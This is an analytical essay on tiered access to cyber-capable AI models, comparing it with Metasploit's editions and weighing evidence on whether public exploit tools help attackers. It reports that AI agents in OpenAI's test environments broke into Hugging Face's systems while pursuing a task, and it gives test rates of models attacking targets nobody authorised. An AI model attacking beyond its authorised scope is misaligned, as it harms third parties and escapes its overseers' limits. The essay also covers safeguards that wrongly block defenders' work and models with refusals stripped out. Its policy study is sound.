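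In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders and gives them OpenAI's general models without the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds the separately trained models, for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced a new model of this kind, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and compared how often different models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

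| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The top two rows barely differ, even though Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to refuse such requests. Turning off a classifier does not undo that training, so OpenAI needed another model for users who do this kind of work. According to Anthropic's published account of Fable and Mythos, it relies more on safeguards outside the model, which it can lift for one customer at a time.

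Training a separate model also lets a developer add skills as well as remove refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks. The results were mixed. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of exploit writing, but Sol did better at writing vulnerability reports and, under standard conditions, on a harder exploit test. (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the cyber model won on every task, which OpenAI's own post contradicts.)

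The most recent model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. OpenAI says it outperforms the general model it is based on, GPT-6 Astra, at most security tasks, including ones that Astra does not refuse. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reports that Irregular, an outside laboratory that tested both, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long, multi-step tasks. The restricted tier therefore still mainly offers permission to do tasks that Astra refuses, along with some extra skill. OpenAI gave both models its highest rating for dangerous cyber capability, "Critical".

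OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised, in response to an incident in July. AI agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. The new safety test gives the model a hard assignment alongside easy targets that it is supposed to leave alone. GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked none. A model that chooses its own steps can attack machines that nobody listed, whereas Metasploit's old automated command kept to the machines that the user had scanned.

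The conditions of access have tightened as the models have improved. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal statements about what they will do. Since September, individual members of Daybreak have had to log in with a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber is initially available only to selected Daybreak Red customers, and by default it accepts requests only from OpenAI-approved networks. OpenAI has also added more frequent check-ins between the model and the company when a user requests high-risk actions, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026).

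OpenAI's data rules have caused more trouble. In late October it told Daybreak Blue members that it would start using sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share data. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with them. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. That may well be true, but members have to trust OpenAI on it, whereas a tester can run the Metasploit Framework on a laptop without sending any work to Rapid7.

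### Google's Fairwind Program

Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, gives governments, hospitals, telecommunications companies and other high-priority defenders early access to advanced models, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google offers these partners the separately tuned 3.5 Flash Cyber, as well as its main models with fewer restrictions.

Google also relies more on timing. When it launched Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, it gave vetted defenders the model first, without cyber safeguards. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. Gemini 4 Carbon also launched with targeted access for defenders in October.

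Under this arrangement, part of the benefit to vetted users is getting the model early. Moore promised Metasploit's users that the free edition would come first, because he wanted to reassure volunteers. Google is trying to give hospitals and governments time to fix their systems before everyone else has the model.

### Results without direct access

Anthropic and OpenAI also let organisations benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can give the model their own instructions, because a malicious user can try to steer it. It is much lower when users receive only a particular kind of output, such as a security alert or a patch.

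Claude Security, the code-scanning product that Anthropic connected to Mythos in August, lets an Enterprise customer select some of its own code for Mythos to search for vulnerabilities. Each finding comes with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit for one of the flaws, and using the scanner does not give access to Mythos anywhere else. Some risk remains, because a precise description of an unrepaired flaw would also be useful to an attacker.

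OpenAI takes a similar approach with security companies and consultancies such as IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike. They can use the Daybreak models in their products and client work, but access stays with the approved partner, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Similarly, when Rapid7's own staff carry out a penetration test, the client pays for the results and does not need to operate the tools.

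### How the tiers compare with Metasploit's editions

The table compares the Metasploit editions with the pairs of models that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in autumn 2026.

| | Metasploit Framework and Pro | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lower tier lacks | Task chains, phishing campaigns, reports and staff support | The model's full help with cyber and biology requests that the safeguards catch | Help with advanced offensive work, plus some specialised skill |
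| What buys entry to the upper tier | Money | Anthropic's approval | OpenAI's approval and a higher price |
| Does the user hold a copy? | Yes, of either edition | No | No |
| Can the company withdraw access? | Not to the Framework; Pro depends on a subscription | Yes | Yes |

The row about entry shows the biggest difference in purpose. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A security team would pay $120 to have either model read ten million tokens of code and write one million tokens of analysis. The prices have been the same since the June launch, so Anthropic is not charging extra for the safeguards missing from Mythos. A criminal cannot buy Mythos openly, however rich, and a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid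 plan.

Metasploit Pro almost reverses this, because the volunteer probably could not afford a subscription but a successful criminal group could.

OpenAI does charge more for its restricted model. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100 per million tokens, well above the general GPT-6 models, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). The job in the example would cost $300. But customers also need Daybreak Red access and then further approval for this particular model, so the price is not what keeps attackers out. It may reflect the expense of training and running a specialised model, or what security companies are willing to pay.

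Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw access only because their customers hold no copy of the model. If either company gave the weights to approved customers, it could no longer limit use to those customers once one of them shared a copy.

### The cost of wrongly blocked requests

Safeguards on the general tier also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the model's safety classifiers conservatively to release the model sooner, and that it expected them to catch some harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

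The figure counts every session in which the classifiers intervened, rightly or wrongly, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about hacking. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be well below 5%, even though security staff would hardly be able to use the model for their jobs. Anthropic said in October that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work".

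Some defensive tasks are still open to everyone. Users of Anthropic's general models can review code for security problems, look for vulnerabilities in their own software, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. The safeguards may interrupt them if they analyse malicious software or check whether an exploit works. Similarly, the general version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but does not write demonstration exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. These limits can hold up routine defensive work, because a team that finds a possible flaw often needs an exploit to learn whether it is serious.

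Biologists lost more access at first, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model when it launched Fable 5. It no longer trusted a narrow filter for biological weapons. By November, the effect on at least some scientific work was small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards. But this benchmark does not measure how often a working biologist gets the weaker model.

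OpenAI's completion rates are informative about security specialists, but they are not error rates, because the company chose advanced requests for the test and wants its general model to refuse most of them. The 1.5% completion rate for general access therefore shows that the restrictions work as intended. The 57.3% rate for GPT-5.5-Cyber is more troubling, because its users had already passed OpenAI's vetting for its most permissive model. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained of persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber reduced the failures from more than four in ten requests to one in twenty.

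Neither company has said what share of legitimate security requests it blocks, which is the figure that matters most to a penetration tester. This share would be hard to measure, because a request for an exploit reads much the same whoever sends it. A better classifier would help with requests that only look like hacking, such as ordinary secure programming, but for real exploit work the developer has to know something about the person asking.

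Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, for example, responders could not use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. Goller told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue had closed that gap.

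It has done so only for organisations that are already members. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its own programme within seven business days, and access to Mythos through an outside cloud provider takes about five more. A company that discovers a break-in can install the Metasploit Framework the same day, but it would need to have applied beforehand to use one of these restricted models.

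## Three views on whether the split carries over

Security researchers and policy writers disagree about whether keeping attackers out justifies that wait. Some think AI developers are roughly right to offer a safeguarded model to everyone and a less restricted one to vetted users. Others want capable models to be as open as the Metasploit Framework. A third group would keep some capabilities out of every public tier until defenders have had time to prepare.

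### Who compares AI with Metasploit

Only a few of these writers mention Metasploit. The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the most direct comparison in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He was responding to a June 2026 US government order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

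Saxe thinks the order repeated an old mistake. People had the same fears about strong encryption in the 1990s, and later about Metasploit, Kali Linux (a version of Linux made for penetration testers) and fuzzing (feeding a program random input until it crashes). Saxe says the people who expected defenders to benefit won the argument each time because they were right.

SecurityWeek made a similar comparison, describing WhiteRabbitNeo, an AI model for security work, as "like Metasploit on legs". In its account, many people disliked Metasploit at first because criminals might use it, but it turned out that criminals could write their own exploits just as fast, while testers gained a quick way to find holes in their own systems.

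The security company Hadrian treats the same history as a warning. In its account, a researcher discovers a technique, somebody turns it into a tool, and a framework packages the tool for repeated use. Open-source publication then lets attackers with little expertise use it. Hadrian names Metasploit as one of four products that began as legitimate tools and became part of attackers' operations.

Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, remembers when anyone could find working browser exploits in Metasploit. Those attacks became less profitable after browser makers removed plug-ins such as Java and Flash. He expects software to adapt to AI similarly, but takes no position on who should have access to Mythos.

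All these writers compare AI with a free toolkit that anyone can download, so their comparisons are more useful for deciding whether to release dangerous tools at all than how to divide them into tiers. The main supporters of tiers and of withholding argue about AI directly or use other precedents, such as laboratories that make DNA to order.

### The gradient of release

In 2023 Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, ranked six ways of releasing an AI system from most closed to most open. More open releases let outsiders study the system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over how people use it.

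| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | A model that only its developer uses |
| Staged release | Access that the developer widens gradually | Mythos Preview from April 2026 |
| Hosted access | Use of the model through a website | A public chatbot |
| API access | A connection for their own programs | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Downloadable | A copy of the model | gpt-oss-120b |
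| Fully open | A copy, with the code and data behind it | The Metasploit Framework is the nearest software equivalent |

Supporters of open models want even very capable systems in the bottom two rows. Supporters of tiers prefer hosted and API access, with vetting for the riskier uses. Those who would withhold a model want to keep it in the top two rows for a while.

Both Metasploit editions belong near the open end. Fable and Mythos share a row because vetting is a rule about users, and a developer can add vetting to any step except the last. Rapid7's split between free and paid editions did not depend on vetting, so it provides little evidence about whether vetting works.

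### A public tier and a vetted tier

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the reasoning for hosted tiers before Anthropic or OpenAI had a programme for security users. A model's weights are both information that people can copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. Publishing the weights gives people both, whereas a developer that hosts the model can give people limited use of the tool and keep the information.

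Shevlane thinks a developer of dual-use technology could not instead publish only the harmless part of the information, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology well also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. A publisher also can't take information back later or stop the first recipients from sharing it.

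An exploit in the Metasploit Framework is information of this kind, since it works equally well for a tester and an intruder.

A hosted service needs two kinds of control. The first governs who may use the model and for what. In Shevlane's example, a developer who wants to prevent people from using a language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, but could also vet users and turn away anyone who plans to make diagnoses. The second stops users from altering or rebuilding the model, since anyone who can retrain it can also remove its restrictions.

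Cybersecurity specialists have a version of this idea called differential access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, define it as shaping who can use cyber-capable models so as to give defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer has three main options, depending on how dangerous the capability is:

- **Promote access.** If the capability is modest or already common, the developer makes it widely available. It may publish the model or pay defenders to adopt it.
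- **Manage access.** For riskier capabilities, the developer checks identities and gives priority to defenders whose work protects other people, such as software suppliers.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer admits only a few defenders. It could also keep the model to itself and test other organisations' systems for them.

Some defenders get access even under the last option. If a developer refused everyone, attackers might still steal the model or build their own, and defenders would have nothing comparable.

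OpenAI argues for making the vetted tier large. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) mainly argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so a developer can safely widen access as it learns more about who is asking. The company wants to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

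OpenAI still makes some of these decisions centrally, because it writes the criteria. It also gave its most permissive model at the time to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. But unlike the invitations Anthropic was using for Mythos Preview, OpenAI's criteria are published and thousands of people can meet them, so a small consultancy can at least find out what it has to prove.

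Moore, Metasploit's creator, doubts that any of this will stop attackers. He said in *Episode 12* (2026), a podcast recorded with the security company SpecterOps, that developers' safety measures hardly matter because people can run many models offline with the refusals removed. He thinks anyone can now have the abilities of a fairly senior penetration tester almost for free. Time used to limit what attackers could do, and only a state such as North Korea could put large numbers of people to work, but Moore thinks everyone can now operate at that scale.

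If Moore is right, safeguards mostly obstruct people who follow the rules. Lawfare agrees that open-weight models are now extremely useful for some offensive tasks. Moore advises defenders to limit what an intruder can reach, keep good logs and learn how their network is connected. His company, runZero, sells software for the last of these, but the advice is still sensible.

The best reply is that attackers with a free model are still worse off than attackers with the best one. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*) that smaller models may achieve results comparable to those of Mythos, but that the user needs more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools. Metasploit became popular largely because it saved people this sort of work, so the difference is probably not trivial. A restricted tier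 can be worthwhile if it preserves part of that difference for long enough. Eriksen did not expect the difference to last, and called it naive to assume that others could not soon match Mythos.

### Capable models for everyone

Rapid7 argued for openness in 2012, though about exploits rather than AI. Some vendors at the time sold exploits only to certain groups. Rapid7 objected that these vendors were imposing their own values on society by letting a government have secret exploits while refusing them to "freedom fighters". It called open source "a big equalizer and inherently democratic", and said security should not depend on who had the most money.

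Critics could make the same complaint about AI. A company that gives Mythos to approved customers is also deciding who deserves a powerful offensive tool, even if it chooses more carefully than an exploit vendor did.

Saxe makes a more practical case, starting from his view that defenders were losing long before modern AI. At the companies where he worked, penetration testers reached their objectives alarmingly often, and security teams had time for only the most obvious risks. AI could give each security engineer a hundred agents that find bugs, spot badly configured systems and help fix both. But Saxe thinks building those agents would take thousands of people, including junior engineers, graduate students and hobbyists. Graduate students and professors, for example, did much of the early work on fuzzing.

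He wants to open frontier models to as many defenders as possible, and he opposes tighter guardrails and rerouting security questions to weaker models. A hosted model with few restrictions would meet much of his demand without publishing the weights, and the developer could still close an abusive account. The Framework is a closer precedent for publishing weights, because nobody can withdraw either after release.

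Hugging Face hosts open models, and its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) defends them more directly. If a hospital runs an open model on its own computers, its staff can adapt the model to their systems and keep sensitive data in the building. They can also use open software to control the model and inspect a record of its actions. Hugging Face recommends requiring human approval for certain steps, but points out that approval means little if the person giving it cannot see what the AI is doing.

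It also questions whether secrecy protects software. AI systems are getting better at analysing compiled programs, so attackers can find flaws without seeing the source code. Only the vendor can fix those flaws if the code is closed, whereas outsiders can help find and confirm flaws in open code, then help write and distribute the fixes.

The provider of a hosted service can change which model answers a request without the user knowing, as happened at the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic told users when it rerouted a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model, but at first it did not tell them when it rerouted suspected distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers protested, and that Anthropic apologised and made those interventions visible two days after the launch. If the model ran on the user's own computer,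 the developer could not secretly reroute requests.

Hugging Face also had practical reasons to want an open model after the July break-in. Daudens, in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, reports that the company's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many containing real attack commands. The team first tried commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the investigation as if it were an attack. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which also kept credentials in the records on the company's systems. Supporters of tiers can reply that the filters would probably not have blocked a team that already had approved access.

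#### The marginal-risk argument

The main defence of open weights against the charge that they help criminals concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed a framework for assessing it. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then asks how serious it would be without the open model and how well existing defences deal with it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of extra harm and asks how hard it would be to prevent.

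Suppose criminals using search engines, Metasploit and existing AI models would break into 1,000 companies a year. If a new open-weight model raised the number to 1,020, its marginal risk would be 20 break-ins. The benefits of publishing the model would have to outweigh those 20, since the other 1,000 would happen anyway.

This is the right way to count, but it favours openness only for models that match what people can already download. The argument is much weaker for a frontier model, because the first model with a new capability may add a great deal of risk, while a second of equal ability adds very little. A long series of releases could also do serious damage even if each one added only a little risk.

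#### Vetting and large firms

Many supporters of openness also think vetting favours large organisations. Nolan reported that some security experts and open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release Mythos to every defender, not just its chosen partners. The Stimson Center worries that restrictions will concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies. The June order also showed other countries that the United States could cut off models they depended on, which might push them towards Chinese ones.

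Even Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who support differential access, think the companies' programmes are too narrow. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large technology firms, while government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. They also say Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital that passes the vetting might still be unable to afford it. Finding more flaws also helps little if the hospital cannot interrupt its systems to install patches. They want the government to negotiate access for important defenders and help them use it.

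A free model would solve the problem of approval but only part of the problem of cost, because someone still has to pay for the computers it runs on and for staff who know what to do with its findings.

#### Who is ahead

Rapid7 assumes that criminals are usually ahead of defenders anyway, and the most serious objection to openness is that a frontier model could reverse this. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and there is no sign that criminals knew about it. If Anthropic had published the weights at once, attackers and defenders could have looked for such flaws at the same time, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

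*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that open weights let a wider range of people automate and scale up attacks.

Saxe replies that attackers were never short of flaws. He argues that if they had been, capable AI should already have produced a visible surge in successful attacks, and he had seen none by the time he wrote. Elze also thinks new flaws are a secondary problem for most organisations, because criminals usually get in with stolen passwords, phishing or flaws the victim already knew about.

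This argument is reasonable for ordinary crime in the first half of 2026 but less convincing about the future. Elze expects AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, and Moore expects attackers to be able to create a new exploit for each target. Existing warning systems would then be much less useful, because nobody else would have seen the attack.

### No public tier until defenders are ready

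The case for withholding a model is also older than Mythos. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. They thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access. The danger was then largely a forecast, and their argument allowed for a hosted model that everyone could use.

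Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public even as a hosted service. Anthropic attributes the decision to a "large increase in capabilities" in the system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested for this increase by asking models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best public model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine.

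The model also reduced the need for expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. It could also use the code changes in a published patch to find the flaw and attack unpatched systems, which had typically taken skilled researchers days or weeks. Over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

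Carlini and colleagues expected AI to benefit defenders more in the long run, but thought attackers might gain in the short run if developers released models carelessly. They cited fuzzing as a precedent. When people first used it at scale, they worried that it would help attackers find more flaws, and it did. Fuzzing later became a standard way of protecting important open-source software.

Saxe also cites fuzzing, as evidence for openness. The two accounts agree on how fuzzing turned out, but differ over how much harm to expect along the way and whether a developer can reduce it by waiting.

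Anthropic also waited because it did not yet have good enough safeguards, and it planned to try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model first. When it expanded Glasswing, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

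Some people outside the programme accepted this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". He thought the risks were credible, partly because maintainers of Linux and other open-source projects were suddenly receiving many good AI-written bug reports, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to get attention.

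Coordinated disclosure is a closer precedent for this policy than Metasploit. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Anthropic gives the maker up to 135 days. Glasswing applied similar reasoning to the tool that finds the flaws. But disclosure has a deadline, and a maker can finish fixing one flaw. No test shows that the world's software is ready for a model, so a company that waits for readiness can always justify waiting longer.

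That gives a private company a great deal of power. CEPA, a think tank, said Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that society was relying on a few private actors who were not accountable to the public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that withholding a model also concentrates risk, because thieves have more reason to steal the weights if nobody else has them. Defenders outside the programme also remain exposed if an attacker gets a similar model.

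Anthropic partly answered the complaint about power by suggesting that an independent body, with members from the public and private sectors, might eventually be the best home for such large security projects. Shevlane had made a similar point about structured access in general, saying that governments or other organisations could decide who gets access. Neither suggestion helped anyone excluded in April, but both show that a developer can withhold a model without permanently controlling who uses it.

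Other critics doubted that withholding Mythos would achieve much. The security company AISLE found that openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, including some that were decades old. This repeats the marginal-risk argument that there is little point in withholding an ability anyone can download. However, AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding a flaw in millions of lines of code and then confirming that it led to a working exploit. Mythos did both without help. Someone could build a system that feeds a large program to a small model piece by piece, but that takes skill and time, and AISLE's test did not measure how well it would work.

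The strongest defence of Anthropic's decision is that it was temporary. Even the Stimson Center, which opposes restriction as a long-term policy, conceded that the decision may have been right for the first model of its kind. Two months later Anthropic moved to a public tier and a vetted one, although nobody had shown that the world's software was ready.

### Four questions of fact

Supporters of the three views disagree less than it first seems. Most want defenders to have powerful models eventually, and Saxe says he would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence pointed that way. They differ mainly over when a developer should release more, and much of that disagreement depends on four questions.

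1. **Who gained from free attack tools?** Saxe and Hadrian draw opposite lessons from Metasploit, and neither settles the matter by noting that both sides used it. If defenders gained more, the equaliser argument has history behind it. If attackers did, the Framework's popularity is a poor reason to publish a capable model.
2. **Do restricted tiers hold?** Vetting is worth little if attackers can get around the safeguards on the public model, borrow an approved account or steal the weights. But a tier that leaks slightly may still be better than none.
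3. **How long does a head start last, and what does it buy?** Withholding makes sense if defenders use the delay to repair important systems. It makes much less sense if rivals catch up within weeks, or if the repairs sit uninstalled.
4. **Who can be trusted to vet?** Whoever does it has to recognise a genuine defender, including one who works alone or in another country. They also need to have little to gain from favouring large customers or political allies.

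## Whether free attack tools helped attackers or defenders more

Researchers can count the attackers who use free tools, but it is much harder to count the attacks that would not have happened without those tools, or the break-ins that defenders prevented by using them. The evidence of harm is therefore better than the evidence of benefit, but this does not mean the harm was greater.

### Which attackers use free tools

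Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to map which groups used which attack tools. He wrote in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) that "very little evidence" supported either side of the debate about publishing such tools. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked whether code from 80 open-source projects appeared in thousands of malware samples that security companies had linked to particular groups. He then added 29 script-based tools from published reports.

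Litvak found users at every level of skill. Some groups pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the code, and the most sophisticated groups, often working for governments, built it into their own toolsets. He thought criminals had a strong reason to use free tools because they had less money than governments. But the espionage group Turla had also used Metasploit for two years to get its first foothold in a network. If the attempt failed, the defenders found only traces of a tool that anyone could have used.

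Litvak's map covers only groups that security companies have identified. It does not show how many victims each group had or what the group would have used without the free tools.

Surveys of control servers, which intruders use to send orders to compromised computers, give a better idea of scale. The security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 of them in 2020, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Metasploit accounted for 1,122 of these, roughly a tenth, and Mudge's commercial product, Cobalt Strike, accounted for 1,441.

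Metasploit ranked second again in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), with more than 10% of the servers that ran offensive security tools. Cobalt Strike had more than half. Metasploit's similar 2020 percentage was a share of all malicious servers, so the two figures do not show a trend.

Server counts may also exaggerate the damage. In Recorded Future's data on victims, Cobalt Strike and another tool, Sliver, accounted for about two thirds of the cases involving offensive tools. Metasploit was not among the top three tools in any of the five countries with the most victims. Many of its servers may belong to testers, students or attackers who failed. Recorded Future believes most of the tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users. Intruders may also use Metasploit to break in and then switch to another tool.

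AI has not made these tools obsolete. The attacker in an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems also used publicly available tools. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, includes the breach in its entry *Obtain Capabilities*.

### Public exploits and later attacks

Flaws with a public exploit attract more attacks, as we would expect if free exploits help attackers. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied every flaw that entered the main public catalogue between June 2016 and June 2018 to predict which ones attackers would use within a year, so that companies could fix those first.

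| Flaws | Number | Share exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With published exploit code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With a module in Metasploit or one of two similar toolkits | 283 | 37.1% |

Part of the difference arises because attackers and exploit writers both prefer to target certain software, such as Microsoft's. After the researchers adjusted for the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references in the flaw's catalogue entry, flaws with a module still had about seven times the odds of being exploited as those without one.

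However, the table also implies that only about 105 of the 921 exploited flaws had a module. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which covers a later version of the system, reports a similar result. In December 2022, 60.5% of the flaws with a Metasploit module drew at least one recorded attack attempt, but only 14.9% of the flaws under attack that month had a module.

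#### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

People write modules for the flaws that attackers already want, because testers and criminals both get the most use from exploits that work reliably, target common software and give full control of the machine. Suppose there are 100 such flaws and criminals would attack 37 of them whatever anyone published. If volunteers write modules for all 100, a researcher will find that attackers exploited 37% of the flaws with modules, even though the modules caused none of the attacks. Adjusting for the vendor and type of flaw only partly corrects this problem.

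Attacks may also lead volunteers to write modules, rather than modules leading to attacks. The 2019 study recorded whether a module existed, but not whether it came before the attacks.

Attacks are also hard to measure. The sensors behind these studies mostly detect attacks by matching known patterns. A public exploit makes those patterns easier to write, so attacks that use the exploit are easier to detect. Jacobs and colleagues also counted every attempt, successful or not, and could not distinguish criminals from researchers and security companies. They believed harmless traffic was a small part of the total but had no reliable way to measure it.

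Some databases count the publication of an exploit as an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an analysis in which 40% of the exploitation records turned out to be entries in a public library of exploit code. Correcting for this reduced the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure from 458 to 86.

#### Evidence from timing

Timing is more informative, because an attack that follows an exploit's release may have depended on it. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix, commissioned the largest study of this kind, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021). The study combined records of fixes at nearly 500 organisations with attack data from the security company Fortinet and other sources, and covered almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020.

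When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. About a third of the flaws that attackers used had public exploit code. These flaws drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others and affected six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the difference was nearly thirtyfold.

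The institute had earlier considered a more favourable explanation, that publishing an exploit merely helps defenders notice attacks already under way. It tested this by checking what happened when security companies released detection signatures, the patterns their products look for. If the attacks had been going on unseen, many should have appeared on a signature's first day, but less than 0.2% of all recorded activity did. The institute concluded that publishing exploits before patches, and perhaps publishing them at all, helped attackers more than defenders.

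The result for exploits released before a patch is fairly convincing. The broader conclusion is weaker, because the institute ruled out two rival explanations but not the possibility that especially attractive flaws lead to both early exploits and early attacks. The study also grouped all public exploits together, so it does not isolate Metasploit's effect.

Some evidence points the other way. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites earlier research by Allodi and Massacci, who concluded that a published demonstration was a poor predictor of real attacks. A demonstration may need a lot of work before it is useful, whereas a Metasploit module is ready to run. That would fit the difference between 16.5% and 37.1% in the table.

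The launch of Project Glasswing was closer to an experiment. The participating companies' own searches with Mythos helped them find and suddenly disclose many more flaws, and outsiders wrote exploits for about the same proportion as before. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the number of these companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to 26 other large firms. The number that attackers used within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month.

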